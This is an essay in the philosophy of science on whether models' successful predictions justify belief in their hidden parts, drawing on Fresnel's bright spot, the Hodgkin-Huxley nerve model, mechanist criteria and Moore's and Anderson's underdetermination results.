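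Cronbach and Meehl gave extra weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival interpretation is unlikely to get them all right. Their example was a questionnaire scale that psychologists had developed by studying patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scorers included Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who dropped out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl listed seven such findings and thought that any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed them. Each is only a weak, directional prediction of the kind Meehl later criticised. But if each had an independent, even chance of being right by luck, all seven would be right only once in 128 tries. The real odds are less impressive, because Cronbach and Meehl chose the examples themselves.

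When a prediction fails, the test, the network or the experiment may be at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. An investigator may change the network to fit the result, but must then collect new data to test the change. Few psychologists have done this. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that researchers rarely use networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

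One can accept a successful network without being a realist. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends networks for testing language models partly because they let researchers study "reasoning" without assuming that it exists as an attribute inside the model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a stricter standard, which Freiesleben rejects for language models: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom objects that a network gives a term a meaning without showing that it refers to anything. A realist can reply that the network's varied successes would be a remarkable coincidence if the term referred to nothing, but this repeats the no-miracles argument.

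### Fresnel's bright spot

The best-known test of that argument comes from optics. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light is a wave. To find the brightness at a spot behind an obstacle, he treated every point on the unblocked part of the wave as the source of a new, smaller wave, then added up the small waves that reached the spot. The light is bright where peaks meet peaks and dark where peaks meet troughs.

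One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He applied Fresnel's method to the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that pass the rim arrive there in step. The centre should therefore be about as bright as if there were no disc, whereas particles travelling in straight lines would leave it dark. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment with a disc about 2 millimetres wide and saw a bright spot there. Fresnel won the prize in 1819. Two astronomers had reported such a spot a century earlier, but few people had noticed, and Fresnel had not used their reports to build his theory.

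Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, calls this the classic example of a successful novel prediction. Yet Fresnel thought that light waves were vibrations in the ether, a material substance that filled all of space. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light is an electromagnetic wave, though he too believed that it needed a material medium. Physicists gave up the ether in the early twentieth century, after Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. Fresnel's theory had passed a very risky test despite being wrong about what light is. The calculation about false theories assumed that they pass such tests by luck, but Fresnel's passed because it was right about enough of light's behaviour to predict the spot.

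### Laudan's list

In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that such cases are common. His list of successful but false theories included the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a special substance, and the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid. It also included theories of vital forces in living things and several kinds of ether. The usual conclusion, called the pessimistic induction, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's successful ones probably are too.

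The pessimistic induction has its own base-rate problem, because nobody has a fair sample of successful theories. But its list of successful but false theories can also serve as a set of counterexamples. If theories can succeed while being badly wrong about hidden things, success alone doesn't justify believing what a theory says about them. Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, reads Laudan's 1981 paper this way, although Laudan endorsed the induction in other work.

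Realists shortened the list by considering only mature theories that had made successful novel predictions. This excludes many counterexamples but not Fresnel's theory, because its prediction of the bright spot is exactly the kind of success realists value.

### Crediting only the parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed a more promising reply. A theory makes many claims, and a success may depend on only a few of them, so realists should believe only the claims that produced the success. Poisson's calculation requires waves that spread out from every point and reinforce or cancel one another, but it doesn't depend on what the waves are made of. Physicists still accept the claims the calculation uses, so on this view the bright spot supported true claims.

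Kitcher treated the ether as a part of the theory that played no role in its success. Psillos conceded that it had played an important role as whatever carries light waves. But he argued that an electromagnetic field can fill that role, and that nineteenth-century physicists had been referring to the field when they wrote about the ether, but mistakenly thought it was a material substance.

Worrall retreated further, to structure. Fresnel had also derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light that strikes glass head-on, they give

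reflected share = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where n is the refractive index, which measures how much the glass slows light down. With n = 1.5 the answer is 4%. Maxwell's theory gives the same equation and the same 4%, although the quantity that vibrates is now an electric field and not a displacement of the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes Worrall's conclusion that more survived the change than Fresnel's successful predictions, but less than his full account of the mechanism. A structural realist believes in the relations that the equations describe and stays agnostic about what stands in those relations.

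An equation's survival is not enough by itself. Stemeroff (2022) points out that its structure must also represent something real, since scientists might keep an equation simply because it is useful. Francis Galton's nineteenth-century law of inheritance held that, on each side of the family, the parent contributes a quarter of a child's inheritance, the grandparents together an eighth, the great-grandparents together a sixteenth, and so on. His fractions still predict averages for some traits in large populations. But the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that modern genetics doesn't treat them as the basic structure of inheritance, so the formula has survived without the structure it seemed to describe.

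### Hindsight and theories nobody has thought of

Stanford's main objection is that realists identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success only in hindsight, once they know which parts later scientists kept. The scientists who held these theories often chose wrongly, taking false claims to be indispensable. Maxwell insisted that energy moving from one body to another must exist in a material medium along the way. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to see how heat could push particles apart unless it was a fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since he could see no other way for them to develop differently. If they couldn't tell which parts of their theories were responsible for the success, scientists today may not be able to either.

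The best realist answer is to examine the derivation and ignore what scientists say they can't do without. In 1818 a physicist could have checked each line of Poisson's calculation and seen that none depended on the ether being solid, fluid or material at all. Maxwell's claim about energy was a judgement about what is conceivable and played no part in calculating the spot. Juha Saatsi argued similarly in 2005 that Fresnel's equations follow from a few abstract assumptions that hold for both an ether and an electromagnetic field. This answer seems right where a derivation is explicit enough to check, but it leaves the realist with modest beliefs. Fresnel's success supports the claim that something about light adds and cancels as waves do, but it provides little evidence about what that something is.

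Stanford's other objection, developed in his 2006 book, concerns unconceived alternatives. Scientists who use inference to the best explanation can choose only among explanations that someone has thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that were equally well supported by the evidence of their day and were accepted by later scientists. The judges of 1818 could compare waves in an ether with streams of particles, but nobody had yet thought of Maxwell's electromagnetic field.

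Anjan Chakravartty replied in 2008 that selective realists can tolerate unconceived theories that preserve the claims they already believe. Someone in 1820 who believed only that light adds and cancels like a wave would have had nothing to retract when Maxwell's theory arrived. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that the historical record is misleading, because scientists have done most of their work since the middle of the twentieth century, while Laudan's examples are mostly older. The best theories have since survived an enormous number of tests. This is more reassuring about atoms than about a psychological model that has been compared with only a few rivals.

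Realists can also answer by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on one theory's predictions. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both light microscopes and electron microscopes. The two instruments work on different physical principles, so it would be strange for both to show something that wasn't there. The match is weaker evidence if technicians adjusted one instrument until its images matched the other's. Hacking put even more weight on scientists' ability to manipulate a hidden thing to produce new effects, which mechanists also value as evidence.

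### What a realist has to show about a hidden step

The realist has to show that the prediction would have failed without the intermediate process. Fresnel's theory passes this test for the adding and cancelling of waves, which the calculation needs to produce the bright spot, but not for a material ether, which the calculation doesn't need.

The same test applies to the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person's unhurried decisions fit v = a = s = 1. A researcher predicts that asking the person to hurry will halve the distance to the bounds and change nothing else, giving 73% correct answers and a mean decision time of 0.23 seconds. If both figures are right, the model has passed a risky test, and the researcher used the accumulating total x to derive them. But the researcher also has to try replacing x with something else, not just deleting it, because almost any model would fail without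 its central quantity.

The Bayesian rival replaces the running total x with an updated probability and can still give the same choices and times. Those results therefore don't show that the person keeps a running total. They may support the claim the two models share, that the person combines noisy evidence over time until some rule ends the process. How much they support it depends on how credit should be divided among rivals that fit equally well. To justify believing in x, a realist needs a successful prediction that the model could not have made with an updated probability, or anything else, in its place.

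## The mechanist view: each part needs evidence of its own

A mechanist looks for the accumulating total x itself, whereas a realist looks for a successful prediction that requires it. For the mechanist, good predictions are a reason to look for a model's parts, but each part then needs evidence of its own. In 1952, for example, two physiologists accurately predicted many features of the nerve impulse, and their successors spent decades finding out which of the model's hidden parts existed.

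### The mapping requirement

Philosophers of biology developed the modern mechanist view from the 1990s onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most now accept a broad definition, on which a mechanism consists of parts that together bring about a phenomenon through their activities, interactions and arrangement. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a standard for models, which philosophers call the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. A model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions:

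- Its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
- The dependencies it posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

For the drift-diffusion model, testing the second condition requires an experiment as well as a search for x in the brain. If the condition holds, pushing the activity that corresponds to x towards a bound should make the decision happen sooner. Neuroscientists have tried to test both conditions by recording from animals' brains and silencing parts of them.

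The philosopher Carl Craver had already defended the underlying idea in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). He gave the example of predicting the sunrise from a rooster's body clock. The prediction is reliable, but resetting the clock would not delay the dawn. Much like Wentworth with gears-level models, Craver argued that models of mechanisms remain useful when conditions change.

### How-possibly and how-actually models

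A person can multiply by sliding two sticks marked with logarithmic scales past each other. As a model of mental arithmetic, the sticks give the right answers by a method that most people don't use. Mechanists call a description of parts that could produce a phenomenon a how-possibly model. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie between the two and fit at least some of what scientists know about the system. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, notes that nobody can tell where a model lies on this scale just by inspecting it.

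A model can also be correct but incomplete. Craver calls such a model a mechanism sketch and warns that words like "encode" and "process" can hide its gaps. Someone who writes that the brain "encodes" a face has named a step without describing it. Adding detail makes a sketch more complete, but it doesn't turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually one, because the added details may be false too. The drift-diffusion model has exact equations, but if key presses are the only evidence for it, it is still a how-possibly model.

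### Using a part to produce effects

Ian Hacking thought that the best reason to believe in a hidden thing is that experimenters can use it. His main example, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), was a device at Stanford that fired electrons spinning mostly in one direction. Physicists built it to find out whether a weak force between particles treats left and right differently, and found that electrons with opposite spins scattered slightly differently. They were using electrons as tools to investigate something less certain, rather than testing whether electrons exist.

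Hacking thought this justified believing in electrons without believing any complete theory of them, a view called entity realism. Members of the same team could disagree about what electrons are and still agree about what the device would do.

But people can be wrong about what they are using. An eighteenth-century chemist who believed that heat is a fluid might have claimed to use that fluid every time he boiled water. Hacking's argument is stronger when an experimenter relies on several specific properties of the thing, changes one, and gets the result that this change should produce. The argument doesn't help with things nobody can manipulate, such as distant stars.

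Craver listed several signs that a part is real, including that scientists can use it to intervene. The part should have a stable set of properties, and scientists should be able to detect it with independent methods. It should exist under the conditions the model is about, and not only in a contrived laboratory preparation. It should also make a difference to the phenomenon, which many real parts of a cell do not.

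### The nerve impulse in 1952

The inside of a resting nerve fibre is electrically negative compared with the outside. During an impulse, the voltage across the membrane briefly reverses, and the reversal travels along the fibre. The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the impulse in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide. Their main technique was the voltage clamp, in which a circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter records the current that crosses it. They could separate the sodium current from the potassium current by changing the ions in the surrounding fluid.

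Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, described the two currents as

potassium current = gK · n⁴ · (V − VK)

sodium current = gNa · m³h · (V − VNa)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, and VK and VNa are the voltages at which potassium and sodium would have no net tendency to cross. Conductance measures how easily an ion crosses, and gK and gNa are the maximum conductances. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1. Each follows an equation of the same form, such as

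dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley also suggested what the variables n, m and h might represent. Potassium would cross at a site only when four similar charged particles were all in position. If each particle moves independently and has chance n of being in position, the chance that all four are in position is n⁴. Sodium would need three particles in position, with chance m³, and a blocking particle out of the way, with chance h. In one fibre, n was about 0.32 at rest and 0.95 after a change of 100 millivolts. Because potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, this threefold increase in n gives a roughly eightyfold increase in conductance.

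Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. If n starts at 0 and approaches 1, n⁴ rises as (1 − e⁻ᵗ)⁴, where t is time in units of n's time constant, and reaches only about 2% of its final value by t = 0.5. If n instead falls from 1 towards 0, n⁴ falls as e⁻⁴ᵗ and has lost about 86% of its value by the same time. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but didn't think it was worth the extra complication.

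So far they had only fitted equations to clamped membranes, which cannot produce an impulse. They then calculated what would happen if the voltage were free to change. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess a value and work through the equations step by step. When the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity. The correct value brought it back to rest, and from it they obtained a constant K of 10.47 per millisecond. The speed is then

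speed = √(K · a / (2 · R · C))

For one fibre, they had measured the radius a (0.0238 cm), the resistivity R of the fluid inside (35.4 ohm-cm) and the membrane's capacitance C (1 microfarad per square centimetre). With these values, the formula gives a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. They compared several other calculated values with experiments, including earlier ones by the biophysicist Kenneth Cole and his colleagues.

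| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Threshold for an impulse, at about 6°C | 6 mV | 8 mV |
| Peak conductance (millimhos per cm²) | 31 to 53 | 40 on average |
| Inductance of 1 cm² of membrane | 0.39 henries | 0.2 henries |

The equations also reproduced the short period after an impulse when the fibre cannot fire again. But the model exchanged too much potassium across the membrane during each impulse, and this one failure remained without a satisfactory explanation.

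By the realist's standards, this was a remarkable success. Hodgkin and Huxley had not adjusted the equations to fit the impulse, and they said they could rarely have foreseen the effect of an adjustment. Yet they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They thought very different equations could probably have described the clamp data and predicted the impulse equally well. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later made the same point by noting that the conductances could have come from a lookup table. A table with the same values would also have given 18.8 metres per second, without assuming any particles.

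They were more cautious about some hidden parts than others. They had already ruled out their first idea, that negatively charged carriers take sodium across the membrane. Such carriers should have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and their records showed no such current. They also found it hard to avoid concluding that something with a large electric charge moves when the membrane becomes permeable. Sodium conductance could grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. At room temperature, the same change would take 25 millivolts if only a single electronic charge moved, so they estimated that about six charges (25/4) move.

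### What later experiments found

Hodgkin and Huxley had treated the sodium and potassium pathways as separate but had also considered a single pathway that first admits sodium and then potassium. In the 1960s, physiologists found that a pufferfish poison, tetrodotoxin, blocked the sodium current and left the potassium current almost unchanged. Another chemical, tetraethylammonium, could block the potassium current without blocking the sodium current. These results strongly supported separate pathways but didn't show what the pathways were. Craver quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille, who recalled that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about the mechanism.

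Evidence for the moving charge came in 1973. If charged parts of the membrane move before sodium can cross, their movement is a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley had seen no such current and estimated that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the maximum sodium current. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla looked for it in squid axons after removing or blocking the much larger currents that ions carry. They added the responses to equal voltage steps in opposite directions, so that the ordinary charging of the membrane cancelled out. A small current remained, now called the gating current. Later measurements on particular channel types gave about 12 charges per channel, twice the 1952 estimate, but confirmed the main idea.

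The gating current is so small that it contributes almost nothing to the impulse. Craver argues that this is why such by-products are valuable. Two possible mechanisms may produce the same impulse but different by-products, so an account of how channels really open must also predict the gating current.

In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre and recorded the current through single channels that open in response to a chemical signal. By 1980 researchers had also recorded single voltage-sensitive sodium and potassium channels. Each channel switched abruptly between closed and open, and the smooth changes that Hodgkin and Huxley had measured were the combined effect of many such switches. The recordings also confirmed Hodgkin and Huxley's suggestion that many ions cross at each of a relatively small number of active sites, since even a current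 of one picoampere carries about 6,000 ions per millisecond.

Structural studies then revealed what Hodgkin and Huxley's "particles" were. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a bacterial potassium channel, which has four identical subunits around a central pore. This channel doesn't open in response to voltage the way the squid's does, but related voltage-gated channels also have four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined separate, negative particles that moved inwards and gathered at a site. The sensors are instead parts of the channel itself, and their positive charges move outwards when it opens. Both movements carry current in the same direction.

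The exponent in n⁴ matches the channel's four sensors, but Craver calls such matches between the equations and the channels imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That goes slightly too far, because the delay that led to the fourth power is a real sign that several things have to happen before the channel opens. But the exponent is a poor way to count them. In 1960 Cole and John Moore made the inside of the axon unusually negative before each test, which lengthened the delay, and they needed n²⁵ to fit the result, though the channel has only four sensors. Later work showed that these sensors do not act entirely independently, although the simple fourth power assumes they do.

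Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the blocking particle was less successful. Part of the sodium channel plugs the pore from inside. In 1973 Armstrong, Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas put a protein-cutting enzyme inside squid axons and found that sodium channels still opened but no longer became blocked. In 1990 Toshinori Hoshi, William Zagotta and Richard Aldrich removed one end of a fruit-fly potassium channel that has a similar plug. The channel stopped blocking itself, and adding the piece back as a loose fragment restored the blocking. Hacking and Craver value this kind of intervention because the experimenters used the part to produce the effect.

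But the plug's movement depends heavily on the movements that open the channel, even though the separate variable h suggests that it is independent. When Aldrich, David Corey and Charles Stevens recorded single sodium channels in mammalian cells in 1983, they found that many channels opened late and then became blocked quickly. The total current in those cells declined slowly largely because of these late openings, whereas the equations attribute the slow decline to slow blocking. Equations can therefore describe the total current well even if they are wrong about which effects belong to m and which to h.

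### Did the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Craver considers the equations for n, m and h phenomenological because they describe how the conductances change without showing what changes them. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley's wider knowledge of ions, currents and membranes gave a partial explanation. He regards it as a sketch that became a full explanation only when researchers found the channels and learned how they work. He supports this reading with the 1952 warning and with Hodgkin's later recollection that he and Huxley had settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations.

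The philosopher Arnon Levy disagreed in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). He argued that the Hodgkin-Huxley model deliberately leaves out molecular details and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. A physicist can similarly explain why a gas pushes a piston without following each molecule. On this view, finding the channels answered a further question rather than filling a gap in the original explanation.

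The 1952 paper supports Levy's reading of what Hodgkin and Huxley claimed about the impulse and Craver's reading of what they denied about the particles. Immediately after the warning, they wrote that simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had calculated. They claimed to explain why an impulse travels and has its particular shape, given the conductance changes, but not to explain the conductance changes themselves. Levy doesn't need the model's success to be evidence for the particles, so the disagreement about explanation doesn't weaken the warning.

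The case also shows why judging a model as a whole can be misleading. The two pathways, the moving charge and the active sites all proved real, but the free particles did not. The blocking part exists but behaves differently from h. Nobody could have distinguished these outcomes from the speed of 18.8 metres per second.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

An axon contains many real things that have nothing to do with the shape of its impulse, so Craver needed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. He described an early version in 2006 and a fuller one, mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if an experimenter can change the behaviour by changing what the part does, and can change what the part does by changing the behaviour. Sodium channels seem to pass this test easily, since blocking them prevents the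 impulse and starting an impulse opens them.

Both halves of the test are necessary. If experimenters only observe that a part becomes active during the behaviour, the part may not help produce it. If they only show that damaging the part stops the behaviour, it may be a background condition. For example, stopping someone's heart will stop them reading, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for reading.

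In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that the second half cannot work as Craver intended. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who requires an intervention on a cause to affect the outcome only by way of that cause. But an impulse partly consists of sodium channels opening, so injecting current to start an impulse changes the impulse and the channels together, rather than changing the channels by way of the impulse. Baumgartner and Gebharter call such interventions "fat-handed".

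Relaxing Woodward's rule so that interventions may change the whole and the part by separate routes doesn't solve the problem, because something that isn't a part might then pass the test if the current happens to affect it too. If the rule stays, no part can pass unless a whole can cause changes in its own parts, which Craver denies. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggested that if repeated attempts fail to change the whole without changing a suspected part, this is evidence that the part belongs to the whole, because its belonging would explain the failure.

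Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 with a revised test. They divided the behaviour into an input and an output and proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism when it lies causally between them. In one experiment, researchers change the input and check whether the part responds. In another, they change the part and check whether the output responds. For example, stimulating the axon opens sodium channels further along it, and blocking those channels stops the impulse from reaching the far end. Neither experiment requires intervening on the impulse as a whole, and each concerns an ordinary cause and effect.

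The two experiments also have to match, so that what the experimenter does to the part corresponds to what the input does to it. For example, when a nerve is stimulated, the impulse warms it by only a few millionths of a degree, while warming an axon by several degrees makes its impulses shorter. The natural warming is far too small to have that effect, but without the matching condition, heat might seem to be a step between the stimulus and the impulse.

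This revision seems to avoid the objection, and it suits the question of intermediate steps well. For x, experimenters would need to show that the evidence on the screen changes some brain activity as the model predicts, and that changing the activity in the same way alters the choice. With only the first result, the activity might merely accompany the decision.

### Explanations without mapped parts

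Some philosophers accept that mechanisms matter but deny that every good explanation in psychology and neuroscience describes one. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf defends psychological models whose parts have no particular location. One example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has a store for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial information, and a central executive that controls them. The boxes in his diagram represent jobs and connections, and the model doesn't imply that each box corresponds to a single place in the brain.

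Weiskopf compares this with economics. A central bank can affect the economy by changing the rate at which it lends to commercial banks, and an economist can study the effect without knowing where the banks are. He therefore rejects Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's claim that psychological models are only sketches for neuroscience to complete. Many are incomplete, but psychologists can fill many of the gaps with more psychology, such as a better account of how a memory store represents words.

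Amos Tversky's model of similarity shows how a psychologist might test such a model without looking at the brain. It rates the similarity of two things, a and b, as

similarity = α · f(a ∩ b) − β · f(a − b) − γ · f(b − a)

The first term measures the features they share, and the other two measure the features that only one of them has. Weiskopf suggests that researchers could support a causal reading of the equation by varying shared and distinctive features and seeing how people's ratings change. This would show that the features matter, but not that people make three separate comparisons and then subtract, because a different process might combine the same features in one step.

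Mechanists can respond that a part may still be a part if it is spread across the brain. Weiskopf objects that if a part can be too diffuse for anyone to describe, almost any complex system will count as a mechanism. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) criticises mechanists more generally for not giving a principled account of what counts as a genuine part. This is a weakness in the mapping requirement, but psychologists still need evidence about the parts of their models. If the two memory stores are distinct, psychologists should be able to disrupt one and largely spare the other. They can test that with a second task, without locating either store.

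Lauren Ross raises a different problem. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, examines an explanation of why physically different neurons behave alike. Some neurons can fire at very low rates just above their threshold, and fire steadily faster as the incoming current grows. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed mathematically that models of many such neurons reduce to the same simple equation near the threshold:

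dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ + (1 + cos θ) · η

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and η measures how far the input exceeds the threshold. The equation gives a firing rate of √η/π, so quadrupling η doubles the rate. It has no terms for sodium channels, potassium channels or other cell parts. Ross argues that the equation explains the shared behaviour because the reduction shows which differences between the neurons don't matter.

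The reduction does start from models with ion channels in them, as a mechanist might reply, but describing each neuron's channels separately wouldn't show why all the neurons follow the same rule. Ross seems right that the reduction is an explanation. It still gives mechanists no reason to demand less evidence for claims about a particular neuron's channels, since it works because many different sets of channels would produce the same result.

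The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a similar case for computation. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, had argued that computational models explain only to the extent that they describe mechanisms. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, replied with the example of normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the activity of a larger group. In a simple version,

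response = own input / (10 + group activity)

If the neuron's input is 20 and the group's activity is 90, the response is 0.20. If a stronger image doubles both, the response is 0.21, so the neuron can signal how its input compares with its surroundings, whatever the overall strength of the image.

Neuroscientists have found this pattern in several senses and species, and different cell processes can produce it. Chirimuuta argues that the best explanation for the pattern is often that it encodes information efficiently. Her account explains why a brain would benefit from dividing. Showing how a particular neuron divides requires separate evidence, because a different process would bring the same benefit.

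Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have tried to keep the mapping requirement while allowing this kind of abstraction. Their version, called 3M++, is partly a defence of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. The model must be abstract but detailed enough to take an actual input, such as an image, and produce the behaviour. Its parts don't have to match individual neurons. No two animals have exactly matching neurons either, so neuroscientists already use statistical methods to relate activity in one brain to activity in another. Cao and Yamins propose to relate the model to a brain by the same principles.

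This reasonably answers the objection that the mapping requirement demands too much detail, and it gives critics a clearer standard for which details a model may omit. But a good match between patterns of activity mainly supports the first half of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, that variables correspond to something in the system. Two networks with different causal connections could both produce activity that predicts the brain's. To support the second half, researchers would have to alter corresponding parts of the network and the brain and check whether behaviour changes in the same way.

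## Can behaviour alone single out one process?

Psychologists can rarely experiment on a person's nervous system as directly as physiologists did on the squid's axon. But they can choose what the person sees or hears, record the response and its timing, and repeat the experiment. Several mathematical results show limits on what such experiments could reveal about an intermediate process, even with unlimited time.

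### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, a study of what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the output depends only on the current state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the states.

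Suppose a sealed box has one button and one lamp. The lamp is off at first, and each press toggles it. A box with two states, "even" and "odd", could do this by switching between them at each press. So could a box with four states that counts 0, 1, 2, 3, returns to 0, and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. Only the four-state box tracks whether the number of presses is a multiple of four. No sequence of presses can reveal which box it is, because in both the lamp is on only after an odd number of presses. Two artificial neural networks can likewise give identical outputs through different internal computations.

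Now suppose another box behaves the same way for 1,000 presses, after which its lamp stays off for good. An experimenter who stops after 900 presses can't rule this design out, but could with 101 more presses. Moore proved that for every finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a longer experiment.

A limit on the number of states solves this problem. If two one-button boxes have at most ten states each and ever respond differently, they will do so within the first 20 presses. But the limit doesn't help us distinguish the two-state box from the four-state box, because they will always respond the same way.

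Moore also showed that if every state of a machine can lead to every other, there is a single smallest machine that behaves the same way. For the lamp, this is the two-state box. It is the best summary of the lamp's behaviour, but an engineer may have built the actual box with a four-state counter because one was available.

### Pictures and descriptions

Moore's machines work in steps, and his experimenter cannot time them. Psychologists do time responses, and in the 1970s many hoped this would settle a dispute about mental images. Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn and others thought people who imagine an object use an internal code with spatial properties, somewhat like a picture. Zenon Pylyshyn, John Anderson and others thought people use abstract propositions, such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle", stored in the same format as the meaning of sentences.

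Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between pictorial and propositional codes for mental images. A claim about a code predicts nothing without further claims about the processes that use it. A theorist can therefore change the code and adjust the processes so that the predictions stay the same.

Anderson proved this with a general construction. Suppose a picture theory has three processes. E turns a stimulus into an internal picture, T transforms one picture into another, and D turns a picture into a response. Let f translate every possible picture into a description, and let f⁻¹ turn the description back into the picture. A description theory can then use these processes:

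1. To encode a stimulus, apply E and then f.
2. To transform a description, apply f⁻¹, then T, then f.
3. To respond, apply f⁻¹ and then D.

If the stimulus produces picture P in the picture theory, it produces description f(P) in the new one. The new theory's transformation turns f(P) back into P, changes P into T(P), and stores f(T(P)). Its last process recovers T(P) and gives the same response, D(T(P)), as the picture theory. Each step in one theory matches a step in the other, so the response times also agree if matching steps take equally long.

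The construction works only if different pictures have different descriptions and both f and f⁻¹ can be computed. It therefore doesn't cover a code that discards information the other code keeps. If people can remember the typeface of a letter they saw, a theory on which they store only "R, tilted to the left" is wrong. Behavioural experiments can show what information people retain, even if they can't show its format.

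Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard. People saw tilted letters and had to decide whether each one was normal or mirror-reversed. They generally took longer when the letter was further from upright, which suggests that they were turning a picture of it in their heads. Anderson wrote down a theory of this kind, in which the person rotates a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until it is upright, then compares it with a stored grid.

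He then wrote a description theory to match. In it, the person stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, and their angles relative to an axis. The person changes the orientation slightly at each step, then compares the list with a stored one when the letter is upright. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 60 degrees needs six steps, or 120 milliseconds, in either theory, and one tilted by 120 degrees needs 240 milliseconds.

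A realist might object that the picture theory predicted the result, while Anderson tailored the description theory to fit it. He replied that assuming an angle changes slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns slowly. A picture theorist could equally have assumed that people set the picture upright in a single jump. The successful prediction is evidence for the combination of a code and a process, but it doesn't show that the prediction succeeded because of the code.

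### The cost of mimicry

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions and listed five fallacies. Pylyshyn also criticised Anderson's argument in 1979. They objected, among other things, that the matching theory may need implausible operations and that limits on time and resources restrict what it can do.

In the general form of the construction, a person who uses descriptions has to redraw the picture, rotate it and describe it again at every step, so they are also using pictures. The extra work takes time. If redrawing and describing take 50 milliseconds each and rotating takes 20, every step takes 120 milliseconds, and a letter tilted by 60 degrees, which needs six steps, takes 720. To match the time the picture theory predicts, the person would have to do everything six times as fast.

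Anderson accepted that his proof needed such adjustments, but thought psychologists knew too little about the brain to rule them out. But a uniform increase in speed may not be enough. If it takes longer to describe a letter with more lines, the description theory predicts slower responses to complicated letters, while the picture theory may not. The speed would then have to increase by a different amount for each letter, just enough to offset the extra work.

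Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but his original paper had already dealt with some of their criticism. He agreed that a theory would be worse if its simplest version had to translate back and forth. He expected a simpler version would usually exist, as it does for the letters, where a person can change the angles without drawing anything. That is a good answer for the letters, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an equally simple process in other cases.

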